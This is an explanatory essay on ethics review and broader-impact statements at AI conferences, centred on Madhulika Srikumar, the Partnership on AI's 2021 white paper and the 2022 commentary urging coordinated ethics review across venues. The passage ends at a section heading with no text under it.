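# Madhulika Srikumar on ethics review and broader-impact statements at AI conferences

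## Srikumar's role and the ethics rules of AI conferences

Madhulika Srikumar is Head of AI Safety at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, civil society and media organisations to develop practices for AI. She is a lawyer by training, with a master's degree in law from Harvard. According to her profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, she earlier held fellowships at New America in Washington and the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi. By August 2021 she was a programme lead in PAI's Safety-Critical AI initiative, where her work included publication norms, which concern how researchers, conferences and journals should handle research that might cause harm when others use it. In 2022 she was first and corresponding author of a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in which she and ten co-authors argued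 for coordinating ethics review across AI venues.

By then the large AI conferences had spent two years experimenting with ways to get authors and reviewers to think about downstream consequences. These are the effects of research on society, usually once someone applies it, and they include accidents and misuse. Some conferences asked authors for a broader-impact statement, a passage on the ethical aspects of their paper and its possible social effects, good and bad. Some gave authors a paper checklist, a set of questions about responsible research to answer at submission. Some added ethics review, in which someone examines a submitted paper for ethical problems or social risk as part of peer review.

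### Why the rules sit with conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at a handful of yearly conferences. Three of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Other researchers review each submission, and the organisers use those reviews to help decide whether to accept it.

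*Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a 2021 Partnership on AI white paper on responsible publication, lists jobs, tenure, grants, citations and prestige among the rewards of formal publication. It concludes that conferences and journals are especially able to influence how researchers behave. Conference research also reaches the market quickly. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Quartz in 2020 that there is "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life. Industry labs write many of the papers, and a start-up can use open-source code without much thought about ethics.

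This power is limited because researchers also release work as preprints, blog posts and code, and NeurIPS does not reject a paper for having already been posted online. A submission may therefore be public before an ethics reviewer opens it. Since a conference that withholds recognition often cannot keep the result from the public, its rules have to work mainly through what authors expect when they plan and write.

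Conferences and publishers also have reputations to protect. In June 2020, a large group of researchers wrote an open letter to the publisher Springer about a paper whose authors claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had said Springer would publish the paper, but Springer replied that the paper had only been considered for a conference and its proceedings, and had been rejected. Partnership on AI used the episode to show what a venue risks when it gives too little thought to downstream consequences.

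Universities already had ethics boards, but these generally do not consider the downstream consequences of research. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) review studies to protect human participants, and other countries have equivalents. An IRB can ask whether the people in a set of photographs agreed to take part, which is a matter of research ethics, the principles for how a study is conducted. It generally does not ask what a police force might later do with a face-recognition system trained on those photographs.

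Partnership on AI pointed to other gaps. Much AI research is privately funded, which can put it outside the American IRB rules. Exemptions for second-hand data may cover the material that researchers use to train models, and exemptions for quality assurance may cover much corporate work. Countries run their boards differently, with no global standard, and the boards are expensive. IRBs can still be useful for AI, but these gaps mean that a researcher can fully satisfy a board without having to consider the public.

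### From a 2018 proposal to the first rules

The idea of using peer review to fill this gap predates PAI's work on it. In March 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and colleagues in the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy published *It's Time to Do Something*, which proposed changing the peer review process to mitigate the negative impacts of computing. PAI's white paper credits the proposal as a basis for its own recommendation on peer review.

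Hecht told Quartz that because researchers' careers depend on publications, changing what papers must contain could change what researchers choose to work on. Someone who has to disclose negative impacts in paper after paper may eventually pick another subject. Hecht wanted applications for research funding to include a similar section on potential harms, which researchers would write before doing the work.

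NeurIPS made the idea a requirement in 2020, when every author had to include a broader-impact statement. The organisers also asked reviewers to flag possible ethical problems, and a separate track handled the flagged papers. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues described the mixed reception in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, their announcement of a workshop at that year's conference. Supporters saw the requirement as a crucial first step towards putting ethical reflection into research. Critics doubted that AI researchers were well placed to reason about social impact, which may require other expertise and the involvement of other people.

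The 2020 rules were also vague. The US National Science Foundation uses the phrase "broader impacts" in funding decisions, where it generally means the benefits of a project. Some NeurIPS authors therefore wrote about benefits, while others thought the organisers wanted only risks. Reviewers had no published NeurIPS guidelines on which practices or outcomes counted as ethically relevant.

The organisers changed the format the next year, and on 26 March 2021 NeurIPS (2021) announced a paper checklist developed with input from dozens of researchers. They borrowed, sometimes word for word, from an existing reproducibility checklist, documentation schemes for datasets and models, and the ethics questions of a language-processing conference. Reviewers could still raise an ethics flag, which sent a paper to ethics reviewers, and they now had published criteria for doing so. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics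 Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) divided those criteria into the potential social harms of a paper and the conduct of the research itself.

Bengio and colleagues name PAI among those who had asked for more structure and transparency. This is decent evidence that PAI's work contributed to the guidelines, but it is no evidence that the white paper led to the checklist, which NeurIPS had announced six weeks before PAI published the paper.

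ICLR instead adopted a code of ethics, which it describes as a set of principles and warns against reading as prescriptive. The code applies to everyone who contributes to the conference, including authors, reviewers, speakers, organisers and sponsors. However, an author who acknowledges a code may produce nothing further for reviewers to read and criticise, unlike one who must write a statement or fill in a checklist.

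### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS no longer requires a section called "broader impacts". In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) still tells authors to consider potential negative impacts, but lets them put the discussion wherever they like. The discussion may not push the paper over its page limit, whereas the 2020 statement did not count towards that limit. An author who discusses misuse in the main text now has less space for results.

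NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. The checklist is part of the paper template and has sixteen questions, which range from whether the abstract matches the results to how the authors used large language models. Authors answer each question "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers and ethics reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper.

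"No" is a legitimate answer. The template's examples of a proper justification are that error bars would have required too much computation and that the authors could not find a dataset's licence. In general, neither "No" nor "N/A" is grounds for rejection.

Question 10 grew out of the 2020 statement. Authors must say whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. In the accompanying guidance, the organisers tell them to consider harm when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. They also limit how far authors need to look. Researchers who improve image generators may fairly mention deepfakes, but those with a generic method for training neural networks need not point out that it would also help people train deepfake generators faster.

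Authors can treat question 10 lightly, as one recent paper shows. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) answered "No" to it in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, which proposes a statistical method for testing hypotheses as data arrive. They justified the answer by saying that the introduction briefly covers one benefit, less abuse of statistical tests, and that they "did not address any negative societal impacts". They gave no reason for the omission, although the guidance calls for one. They also answered "No" on error bars, but there they explained that the bars made the plots harder to read and that, with 1,000 runs per experiment, the averages were fairly accurate anyway. The gap hardly matters for a paper on statistical testing, but an author with something to hide could fill in the form the same way, and only an attentive reviewer would object.

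Reviewers can object on ethical grounds. NeurIPS tells them to reward authors who are open about limitations and negative impacts, and it reserves the two highest overall scores for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations". So answering "No" does not in itself hurt a paper, but ignoring a serious risk can still lead to rejection.

The review form lists eight categories of major concern, including human subjects, privacy, security, discrimination and environmental impact. If a reviewer ticks one, the paper goes to ethics reviewers. The organisers want reviewers to use this flag when they need an expert's advice. If a violation is obvious, as with a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, the reviewer should go straight to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews.

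Ethics reviewers have only an advisory role. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to review up to five papers, mostly in two weeks of July, and to recommend ways of reducing harm. Authors can read the comments and reply. The programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, but only in extreme cases. When this happened in the past, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. Outsiders therefore have little chance to see how NeurIPS handled a particular case.

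ICML has kept the separate statement. Its call for papers allows eight pages for the main text and unlimited pages for references, appendices and the impact statement, so the statement takes no space from the results. Under ICML's *Research Ethics* policy, which the organisers adapted from the NeurIPS code, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications, but they need not address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the EU's AI Act where it applies. Reviewers flag problems under six headings, but suspected plagiarism, fraud and similar misconduct go to the programme chairs instead of ethics review.

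The code of ethics remains the general standard at ICLR, and the organisers expect contributors to acknowledge it. NeurIPS covers reproducibility in its compulsory checklist, while ICLR has an optional reproducibility statement that doesn't count towards the page limit.

Other venues have copied these models. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, tells authors that a negative answer is acceptable if properly justified. Its wording is almost the same as that of NeurIPS, and it uses the same example of a missing licence. *Ethics* (2026), which the European machine-learning conference ECML PKDD drafted in February, was inspired by ICLR's code.

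### Who did what at PAI

Srikumar is now the person most closely associated with the 2022 commentary, but Rosie Campbell did much of PAI's early work on the subject.

Campbell, then at the Partnership on AI (PAI), organised the NeurIPS workshop of 12 December 2020 with Carolyn Ashurst of the Future of Humanity Institute, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The workshop lasted a full day and consisted mostly of panel discussions. Campbell explains in PAI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* that the organisers thought social media was a poor place for productive disagreement about impact statements and wanted longer, structured conversations.

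Campbell chaired the panel on ethical oversight in peer review. Hecht sat on it with the philosopher Heather Douglas and Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher who was advising NeurIPS on ethics. Other panels covered harms from AI research, controversial applications, ways of anticipating risk, and the possible role of funders and journals. Sherry Stanley of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, spoke on the harms panel. Miles Brundage of OpenAI took part in a case study on language models. OpenAI had released its model GPT-2 in stages, which was an early test of withholding research. The organisers also accepted fifteen papers. Srikumar is not listed as an organiser or speaker.

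PAI published the white paper on 6 May 2021, with six recommendations on disclosure and review. According to its acknowledgments, Campbell led the project and the writing, Srikumar provided feedback, and Hudson Hongo edited the text. The acknowledgments also list nine people outside PAI who made significant contributions, and include a warning not to read the paper as the view of any one member organisation.

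Srikumar was publicly involved in this work by 2021. In *Publication Norms in Responsible AI (#2)*, Srikumar and Campbell (2021) invited researchers at ICLR to an informal online discussion of the practical difficulties created by the new NeurIPS requirements. They ran it twice to suit different time zones. On 25 August, Byford and Srikumar (2021) discussed the subject of the white paper for forty minutes in *60. Responsible AI Research with Madhulika Srikumar*, an episode of the *Machine Ethics* podcast. The listed themes include GPT-2, scientific openness, social impact assessments and "proportional ethical reflection", the idea that the more a paper contributes, the harder its authors should think about its consequences.

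## Judging how authors discuss harm and judging the risk itself

In its 2021 white paper, Partnership on AI proposes that conferences divide the review of risky submissions. Peer reviewers would judge whether the authors had thought carefully about possible harm, and a separate panel would judge whether the research is too dangerous to publish as it stands.

PAI first had to separate several topics that people discuss as responsible research: research ethics, downstream consequences, research integrity and research culture. Research integrity means reporting honestly and transparently, so that others can trust and repeat a result. A researcher who invents accuracy figures for a face-recognition paper violates it. Research culture concerns the working lives of researchers, such as whether the head of a laboratory exhausts students to meet a deadline. The categories overlap, since an exhausted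 student has little time to think about who might misuse a system.

"Broader impacts", the phrase NeurIPS chose in 2020, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Some authors wrote only about benefits or only about risks, while others took the phrase to include integrity, culture and ethics as well. PAI thinks this last reading may have been closest to what the organisers meant. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, add that the organisers gave little explanation of the statement's precise purpose, which might have been to raise awareness, catch unethical research or make authors take responsibility.

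The decisions showed the same mixture. NeurIPS sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic datasets. A badly written statement and a badly sourced dataset are different faults, and a conference can't judge from either whether the finished method is dangerous.

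### The six recommendations

PAI addresses two recommendations to each of three groups:

1. Researchers should report their contribution and motivation, the possible downstream consequences, and the computing power they used. The last item also indicates what a malicious group would need to train a similar model.
2. Researchers should make downstream consequences a normal topic of discussion, for instance in seminars.
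3. Research leaders should review these consequences early, including when ideas are still taking shape.
4. Research leaders should commend people who identify negative consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how well authors engage with downstream consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process to evaluate the risk itself.

PAI expects that if research teams deal with risks early, conferences should rarely have to withhold a paper.

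### What each group of reviewers decides

Under the scheme, peer reviewers assess a paper's discussion of harm much as they assess its discussion of earlier research. They check whether the discussion of harm is broad, deep and relevant enough and cites the right work, but they do not decide whether the risk itself is acceptable. If the discussion is thin, they count that against the paper and tell the authors why.

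This part builds on the 2018 proposal by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), *It's Time to Do Something*. They wanted reviewers to insist that authors discuss all reasonable impacts and support their claims with evidence. In most cases, authors and reviewers would not have to agree on whether an impact was good or bad, as long as the paper listed it. Hecht and colleagues would even publish papers that everyone expected to do more harm than good. Researchers would face the penalty later, when their peers considered their choice of projects in hiring and promotion decisions.

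PAI adds a check before publication. When a paper meets the normal standard but someone flags it as a significant risk, experts from several disciplines look for a way to publish it in some form. They might redact details that would help an attacker, release the work in stages or restrict the code to vetted people. They would withhold the paper only in rare cases.

For these options, PAI cites Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). They distinguish what a team releases, when, and to whom, rather than treating release as a yes-or-no choice. For example, a team can publish a paper without its trained model, or wait until someone else has reproduced the result.

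Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) also favour a separate panel in a later report for the Computing Research Association, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*. If ethics is left to the ordinary reviewers, they may lack the expertise, and if it is left to the area chairs, they may end up with too many cases. These are good practical reasons, but PAI has a more interesting one, which concerns what authors are willing to admit.

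### Why authors might hide risks

PAI does not set out its argument formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Authors know their own work best, so a conference needs them to explain what could go wrong.
2. Authors want the conference to accept their papers.
3. If the conference rejects papers because of the risks that authors list, listing a serious risk makes rejection more likely.
4. Authors can often leave a risk out without anyone noticing.
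5. Therefore some authors will hide or play down serious risks, and the conference will lose the information it asked for.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. The first needs qualifying, as PAI itself acknowledges, because authors know their methods but predicting wider effects on society also takes other expertise. PAI leaves the fourth premise unstated, and it is true only of some risks. Reviewers will notice if a paper on fake video never mentions fraud, but only the authors may know about an odd failure they saw in testing. PAI offers no measurements to support the conclusion, but Prunkl and colleagues give reasons to believe it, including pressure on company researchers to play down risks that threaten their employer's business.

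Even if the argument is sound, moving the decision to another panel will not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a panel would restrict a paper with probability *r* if it knew about a certain risk, and would discover that risk without the authors' help with probability *p*. Authors who keep quiet reduce their chance of restriction from *r* to *p* × *r*. If *r* is 50% and *p* is 20%, silence cuts the chance from 50% to 10%. If the panel investigates well enough to raise *p* to 80%, silence only cuts it to 40%. Authors will be just as tempted to keep quiet if the new panel has the same *p* and *r* as the old committee.

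The scheme depends on the panel looking for risks itself and preferring a staged release to a rejection, so that authors lose less by being honest. It also depends on peer reviewers giving credit for candour. PAI asks for all of this, but it only warns against judging a paper *solely* by the risks that its authors list. The panel may still read the list, so a candid author still takes some extra risk.

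### How much authors should write

PAI's rule of thumb is that authors should reflect in proportion to their contribution. All work that improves face recognition shares the risk that someone will use it for surveillance, so repeating this in every paper adds little. PAI wants authors to discuss what their own advance makes newly possible and to cite earlier work for the rest. A short statement with a citation may be enough for a small improvement, while a breakthrough or a novel application calls for a longer discussion. Work that is closer to applications or has higher stakes also calls for more discussion, so a system that predicts people's economic behaviour needs more than a generic training method.

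The difficulty is that small advances can have large effects. PAI concedes in a footnote that a slight improvement to a harmful technology could push it past a tipping point and into widespread use. As an example, Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that researchers could generate fairly convincing photographs of non-existent faces well over a year before websites let anyone do it with a click. The websites required little new science, but they mattered a great deal to people who create fake accounts.

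PAI leaves such cases to the separate panel. If the harms are already well known, making the authors list them again achieves little, and it is more useful to decide whether to delay or restrict publication. But if the advance makes a harmful technology vastly more scalable, PAI wants the authors to discuss that. PAI thus ties the length of the discussion mostly to the contribution and the need for a panel to the risk. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which advised PAI after two public workshops, had suggested a simpler rule under which the requirements for publishing a paper become stricter the more risk reviewers see in it.

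PAI's version relies on someone flagging the incremental paper, and a one-sentence impact statement gives a busy reviewer little reason to flag it. The panel also considers papers one at a time, but Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that two results that look harmless on their own can become dangerous in combination, and neither would be flagged.

### A face-swapping paper under both systems

An invented submission shows how the scheme would work. A team has a method for replacing a face in live video. Earlier methods needed several minutes of footage and an expensive graphics card, but this one needs only one photograph and a laptop. The team plans to release its code and trained model.

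The paper's authors name film effects as a legitimate use and cite earlier work on fake pornography. They mostly discuss what has changed. Anyone with a photograph online is now a possible target, and a fraudster could impersonate someone on a video call. They also suggest how software might detect the swap.

The peer reviewers rate this discussion highly because it addresses the new capability and its length suits the size of the advance. They would have asked for more if the authors had only mentioned "possible misuse for deepfakes". The harm is serious and one reviewer flags it, but none of them marks the paper down for it.

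The panel includes a fraud investigator, a specialist in online abuse and a computer-vision researcher. They start from the method instead of the authors' list, and the fraud investigator notices that it might fool the video checks that some banks use to identify customers. They also ask questions that Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend, such as how much skill a criminal would need and whether the tool fits easily into existing scams. They worry most about the trained model, because it removes the need for skill. They recommend publishing the paper, giving the model only to vetted researchers and holding back the code for six months while others build detectors. If the written description were enough for anyone to rebuild the tool in an afternoon, these measures would achieve little, and the panel would have to consider advising against publication.

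Suppose the same paper goes to a single committee that rejects submissions when the authors' own list of risks looks bad enough. The committee reads about impersonation and fake pornography and rejects the paper, but it accepts one from a rival team that uses the same method and writes two vague sentences about misuse. The first team sees this and cuts its own discussion of risks before submitting elsewhere. The public still gets the unrestricted model, with a worse account of its dangers and no time to prepare.

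Neither arrangement helps if the team posted everything online before submitting. Cranor and colleagues call preprint archives a "work in progress" in this respect and offer no solution.

### What could go wrong with the scheme

PAI discusses the risks of its own advice in a separate part of the white paper, beginning with the extra work it creates. Authors already rush to meet deadlines, and reviewers are overstretched. The proportional rule spares most authors a long essay, and PAI suggests a database of experts whom conferences could consult, but a database would not give anyone more free time. PAI admits that conferences generally don't pay reviewers directly and that some of the outside experts may have no employer to support the work. According to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS received over 11,000 submissions in 2020, and the strain has continued. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automating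 reproducibility checks, describes human peer review as "increasingly overwhelmed" in its own answer to the NeurIPS question on broader impacts.

The extra step also takes time, which could disadvantage researchers whose papers are flagged. Cranor and colleagues advise conferences to consider the motives of people who raise objections. A reviewer who works on face-swapping could flag the invented team's paper to publish a competing result first. PAI recognises that researchers fear others will publish before them during a long review, but it proposes no safeguard against malicious flags.

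A careful process may also give people false confidence. If everyone believes that reviewers have found all the risks, a missed one could do more damage than it would have without the review. PAI replies that authors need not list every risk, since the aim is to practise anticipating harm, and that reflection should continue as the research develops. That advice suits a laboratory, but a conference normally reviews a paper once and then accepts or rejects it, and readers may take acceptance as ethical clearance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly feared that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research.

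The proportional rule gives authors a reason to understate their contribution, since a smaller advance requires less reflection. PAI acknowledges this but offers no remedy. The problem is probably limited, because authors who understate their work may fail to get it published. They could still claim a large advance in the introduction and a small one in the impact statement, but reviewers can compare the two. PAI also fears that companies will discuss minor harms to distract from those tied to their main business. The separate panel helps with this, provided that it does its own investigation.

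A frank discussion of misuse could serve as a guide for malicious users. PAI says authors should still submit the full discussion for review, after which the conference could publish a redacted version. Redaction protects against misuse but undermines the rest of the scheme, because incremental papers are supposed to cite earlier, thorough discussions of harm and cannot cite the redacted parts. Secrecy may also delay defences. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the example of cloned voices in telephone scams. Publicity may give criminals ideas, but it may also create the public concern that gets telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake.

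PAI faces a more basic conflict over openness. Its founding tenets commit it to open research, as Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley note in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, and restricting code goes against that commitment. Pressure to show social benefits could also discourage basic research. PAI replies that researchers should publish most work as widely as possible and restrict it only in the rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. It doesn't say how to recognise those cases.

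Restrictions can also serve interests other than safety. PAI concedes that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding code for safety or to protect its commercial secrets. Under the two-review scheme, a company protecting its secrets could keep its model private and still get credit for a publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restrictions may concentrate power in a few research groups, while groups that ignore the restrictions gain an advantage. In its *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal institute considered the possibility of a "black market" for AI research. Still, a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time, as in the face-swapping case.

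### Agreeing on what is dangerous

The last objection PAI answers is that judgements of risk are subjective and vary between cultures. It replies that peer review works tolerably well although reviewers often disagree about quality, and it suggests human rights law as common ground. The comparison with peer review is too reassuring, because Prunkl and colleagues cite many studies in which ethics boards reached very different verdicts, even though those boards consider only the people in a study. Human rights law can rule out some extreme uses, but it will rarely help a panel decide whether to delay releasing code by six months.

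To make these judgements more consistent, PAI suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels biologists use to classify microorganisms by risk and set matching precautions. Ovadya and Whittlestone explain that level 1 allows work on an open bench, while level 4, which covers Ebola, requires special clothing, an airlock and special waste disposal. PAI's provisional signs of high risk in AI research include making an activity vastly more scalable, involving vulnerable communities and helping to impersonate humans. The face-swapping paper would show at least two of these signs.

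The analogy to biosafety levels has limits. A laboratory can look up the level for Ebola, but a face-swapping method is harder to rate because it can be used to repair a film or commit fraud. Biosafety levels also set out how to contain a pathogen, whereas nobody can contain a file once others have copied it.

PAI also asks whether AI needs something like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. Its best-known case concerned two papers on changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In December 2011 the board advised redacting both because of fears about bioterrorism and accidental release, according to CIDRAP News's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Three months later it considered revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous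 vote to publish Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's paper after further revision. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributes the board's change of position to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health.

PAI cautions that the board is American, whereas AI research is global, and that because the board reversed its position, nobody learned whether the journals would have followed its original advice. The first caution mattered in this case. Even after the US government accepted the board's new position, the Dutch government used export-control laws to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper to *Science*, as CIDRAP News reported in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The 12–6 vote is also discouraging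 for a conference, whose panel would have less time and many more papers.

The board has since been asked to consider AI directly. On its page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the US National Institutes of Health says the board's current task is to advise on computational models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including how researchers should release them. But the page lists only five voting members, out of a possible 25, and no meeting since November 2024. Some legislators want a stronger body. The US Government Accountability Office describes bills from 2025 that would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk biology. This board would act before experiments begin, which is also when PAI wants AI laboratories to start their own reviews.

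## The 2022 case for coordinating ethics review

By 2022 conferences were trying several kinds of ethics review, and PAI had proposed another, but nobody knew which worked. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) urge conferences and journals to find out together. Three of the eleven authors worked at PAI: Srikumar, its chief executive Rebecca Finlay, and Hudson Hongo. Rosie Campbell, who had led PAI's white paper, was by then at OpenAI. The others came from universities, policy institutes, a British government advisory body, Meta AI and the software company ServiceNow.

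### Why venues should work together

Srikumar and her co-authors argue that nobody can anticipate and reduce the harms of research without the researchers, who know their work best. Some conferences and journals had therefore begun asking researchers to think about harm, but most had not. Those that had were using different methods, from a code of ethics to a compulsory statement. The few studies of how researchers responded all concerned NeurIPS 2020, so organisers had little idea what worked. The last step of the argument, left mostly implicit, is that organisers who act alone see only how their own authors respond to their own rule, usually once a year, so they learn slowly and may repeat other people's mistakes.

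Srikumar and colleagues make three recommendations, the first of which is to study how researchers respond. Organisers and editors would survey authors and reviewers, analyse the answers with information scientists and publish the findings. As a preliminary measure, Srikumar and colleagues suggest checking whether researchers become more explicit about the downsides of their work. That is fairly easy to measure, but an author can write more about harm without changing the research.

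They also want experiments in more subfields. NeurIPS, which is mostly about methods and theory, had been reviewing papers for ethics since 2020. The leading computer-vision conferences had not started, even though their papers are closer to real applications. Finally, they want regular forums where organisers and editors can compare experiences with funders, social scientists, legal scholars, public-interest advocates and policymakers. A yearly workshop at a large AI conference would be a start.

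Later research in computer security gives some support to the idea that venues learn little alone. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers about ethics rules at that field's four leading conferences. One senior researcher said that every chair wants to try something new and that "we conduct a little too many experiments without evaluating them". Half of the interviewees noted that the rules change from year to year, and one knew of a paper that one conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Twenty interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that the commentary's recommendations need to be adopted together, because more experiments without more evaluation would add to the confusion.

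### What the commentary adds to Prunkl and colleagues

Srikumar and colleagues say they are building on Prunkl and colleagues, who assessed the NeurIPS requirement in early 2021 and grouped their suggestions under transparency, guidance, incentives and deliberation. Prunkl and colleagues had asked organisers to explain the purpose of impact statements, publish data on how well the statements worked and discuss their future in public. Two of the commentary's three recommendations extend this advice from one conference to the whole field. The call for experiments in other subfields and the suggestion that review could start as voluntary are newer.

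Srikumar and colleagues also take more for granted than Prunkl and colleagues do. Prunkl and colleagues thought a conference should keep its requirement only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and they left open whether other measures might work better. Srikumar and colleagues call ethics review "an important first step" and mostly ask which form it should take. A study designed on that basis could compare checklists with statements without testing whether either is better than nothing.

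Their demand that venues state the purpose of review is useful because organisers would have to test different aims differently. For individuals, they suggest, the aim could be to encourage reflection. For the community, it could be to build a sense of shared responsibility and, in the longer run, to identify and reduce harm. If organisers want authors to reflect, they can ask whether writing the statement raised anything new. If they want less harm, they have to check whether anyone changed a dataset, a method or a plan for releasing code, since a rule could easily prompt reflection without reducing harm.

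In interviews by Hantke and colleagues, 18 of the 20 interviewees thought ethics rules should, among other things, improve awareness and norms among security researchers. The two who didn't mention this were the only ones who thought the conferences had already reached their goals.

### Asilomar and Bermuda

Organisers also need some agreement among researchers before they can enforce a rule. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper whose authors measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debates, the conference's committee published the paper with a statement about its ethical problems. The committee had no settled standard to apply because researchers had not agreed on what was acceptable. Srikumar and colleagues similarly say that codes of ethics have proved insufficient without shared norms and discussion.

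They cite two sets of meetings in biology as precedents for their forums. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. In the 1990s, the funders of genome research met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should share DNA sequences quickly.

Both precedents are encouraging, but in each case the research funders could enforce the agreement reached at the meeting. After Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health made safety guidelines a condition of its grants, and the Bermuda funders could do the same with data sharing. AI conference organisers have no grants to withhold, and companies pay for much AI research themselves. Bermuda is also a precedent for openness, so we can learn little from it about how scientists might agree to hold something back.

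Srikumar and colleagues include funders in their proposed forum, which would help with university research. They also want it to be broader than a meeting of scientists. Here they draw on Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut's proposal for a global forum on gene editing, which would consider whose views are missing and who holds too much power.

### The workshop of February 2022

PAI had already helped run a small forum of this kind. On 16 February 2022, CIFAR, a research organisation based in Canada, held a three-hour workshop with PAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI. Srikumar was one of five organisers. CIFAR's report on the workshop, *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), lists 29 participants, including three of her future co-authors.

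The workshop alternated between talks and open discussion. Deborah Raji, who had co-chaired ethics review at NeurIPS in 2021, described how that process developed. Margarita Boyarskaya of New York University spoke about why researchers fail to imagine harm. Kristy Milland, a former crowdworker who had gone into labour law, spoke about the people who label data for AI research. Participants then split into three groups to work on proposals.

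They saw a case for checklists, since a good question can get an author started, but also a case against them. Boyarskaya argued that checklists tend not to account for differences between technologies and hide the norms of the people who wrote them. Others feared that authors would address the listed items and overlook harms that are harder to spot, or that organisers would let checklists replace impact statements, as NeurIPS had more or less done the year before.

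Later evidence supports both sides. Grant applicants at Stanford University answer an open question about the risks of their projects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that one engineer found it very difficult to look for flaws in their own project and wanted specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A social scientist also wanted more help, but worried that statements would start to follow a template. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) firmly supports statements, calling for a compulsory extra page and warning that checklists make researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy.

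The workshop first proposed combining a checklist to prompt authors with an open-ended statement to make them examine their own assumptions. Its second proposal was to train researchers and reviewers. Participants wanted exercises instead of lectures, and suggested that conferences share case studies and lists of experts and problematic datasets. They left organisers to decide whether training should be compulsory.

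They also proposed involving people affected by AI, including crowdworkers. Organisers would pay for their travel and ask what else they wanted in return, since speaking at a conference may be worth less to a crowdworker than to an academic. A fourth proposal was to give awards for careful ethical work and perhaps bar papers that show little ethical awareness from other prizes. Participants broadly agreed that "carrots are better than sticks".

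The last proposal was to slow publication with rolling deadlines and the chance to revise and resubmit. Because authors often take a rejected paper to another conference, participants also suggested requiring them to include their earlier reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) suggest a narrower version, in which authors would confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. This is probably the clearest practical use for coordination, because a conference that adopts the rule alone has to rely on authors to report honestly what happened elsewhere.

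### Do researchers have the expertise?

The commentary's first premise, a plausible one, is that anticipating the harms of AI research requires AI researchers. Critics of the 2020 NeurIPS rule had already doubted that researchers could do this themselves. Prunkl and colleagues cite an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt they lacked the expertise. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

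In 26 of 35 smaller projects at Stanford, reviewers from fields including anthropology, philosophy and medicine likewise raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. This doesn't prove that the applicants missed anything serious, since a panel whose task is to find problems will usually find some. But it is a good reason not to rely on authors alone to identify such issues.

Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt their own expertise. They reply that review has to include a diverse group of researchers and ethics reviewers, as well as people who face the harms. They don't explain how conferences would find enough of these people, and workshop participants reported that recruiting reviewers from other disciplines was still difficult.

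### Does voluntary review reach the unwilling?

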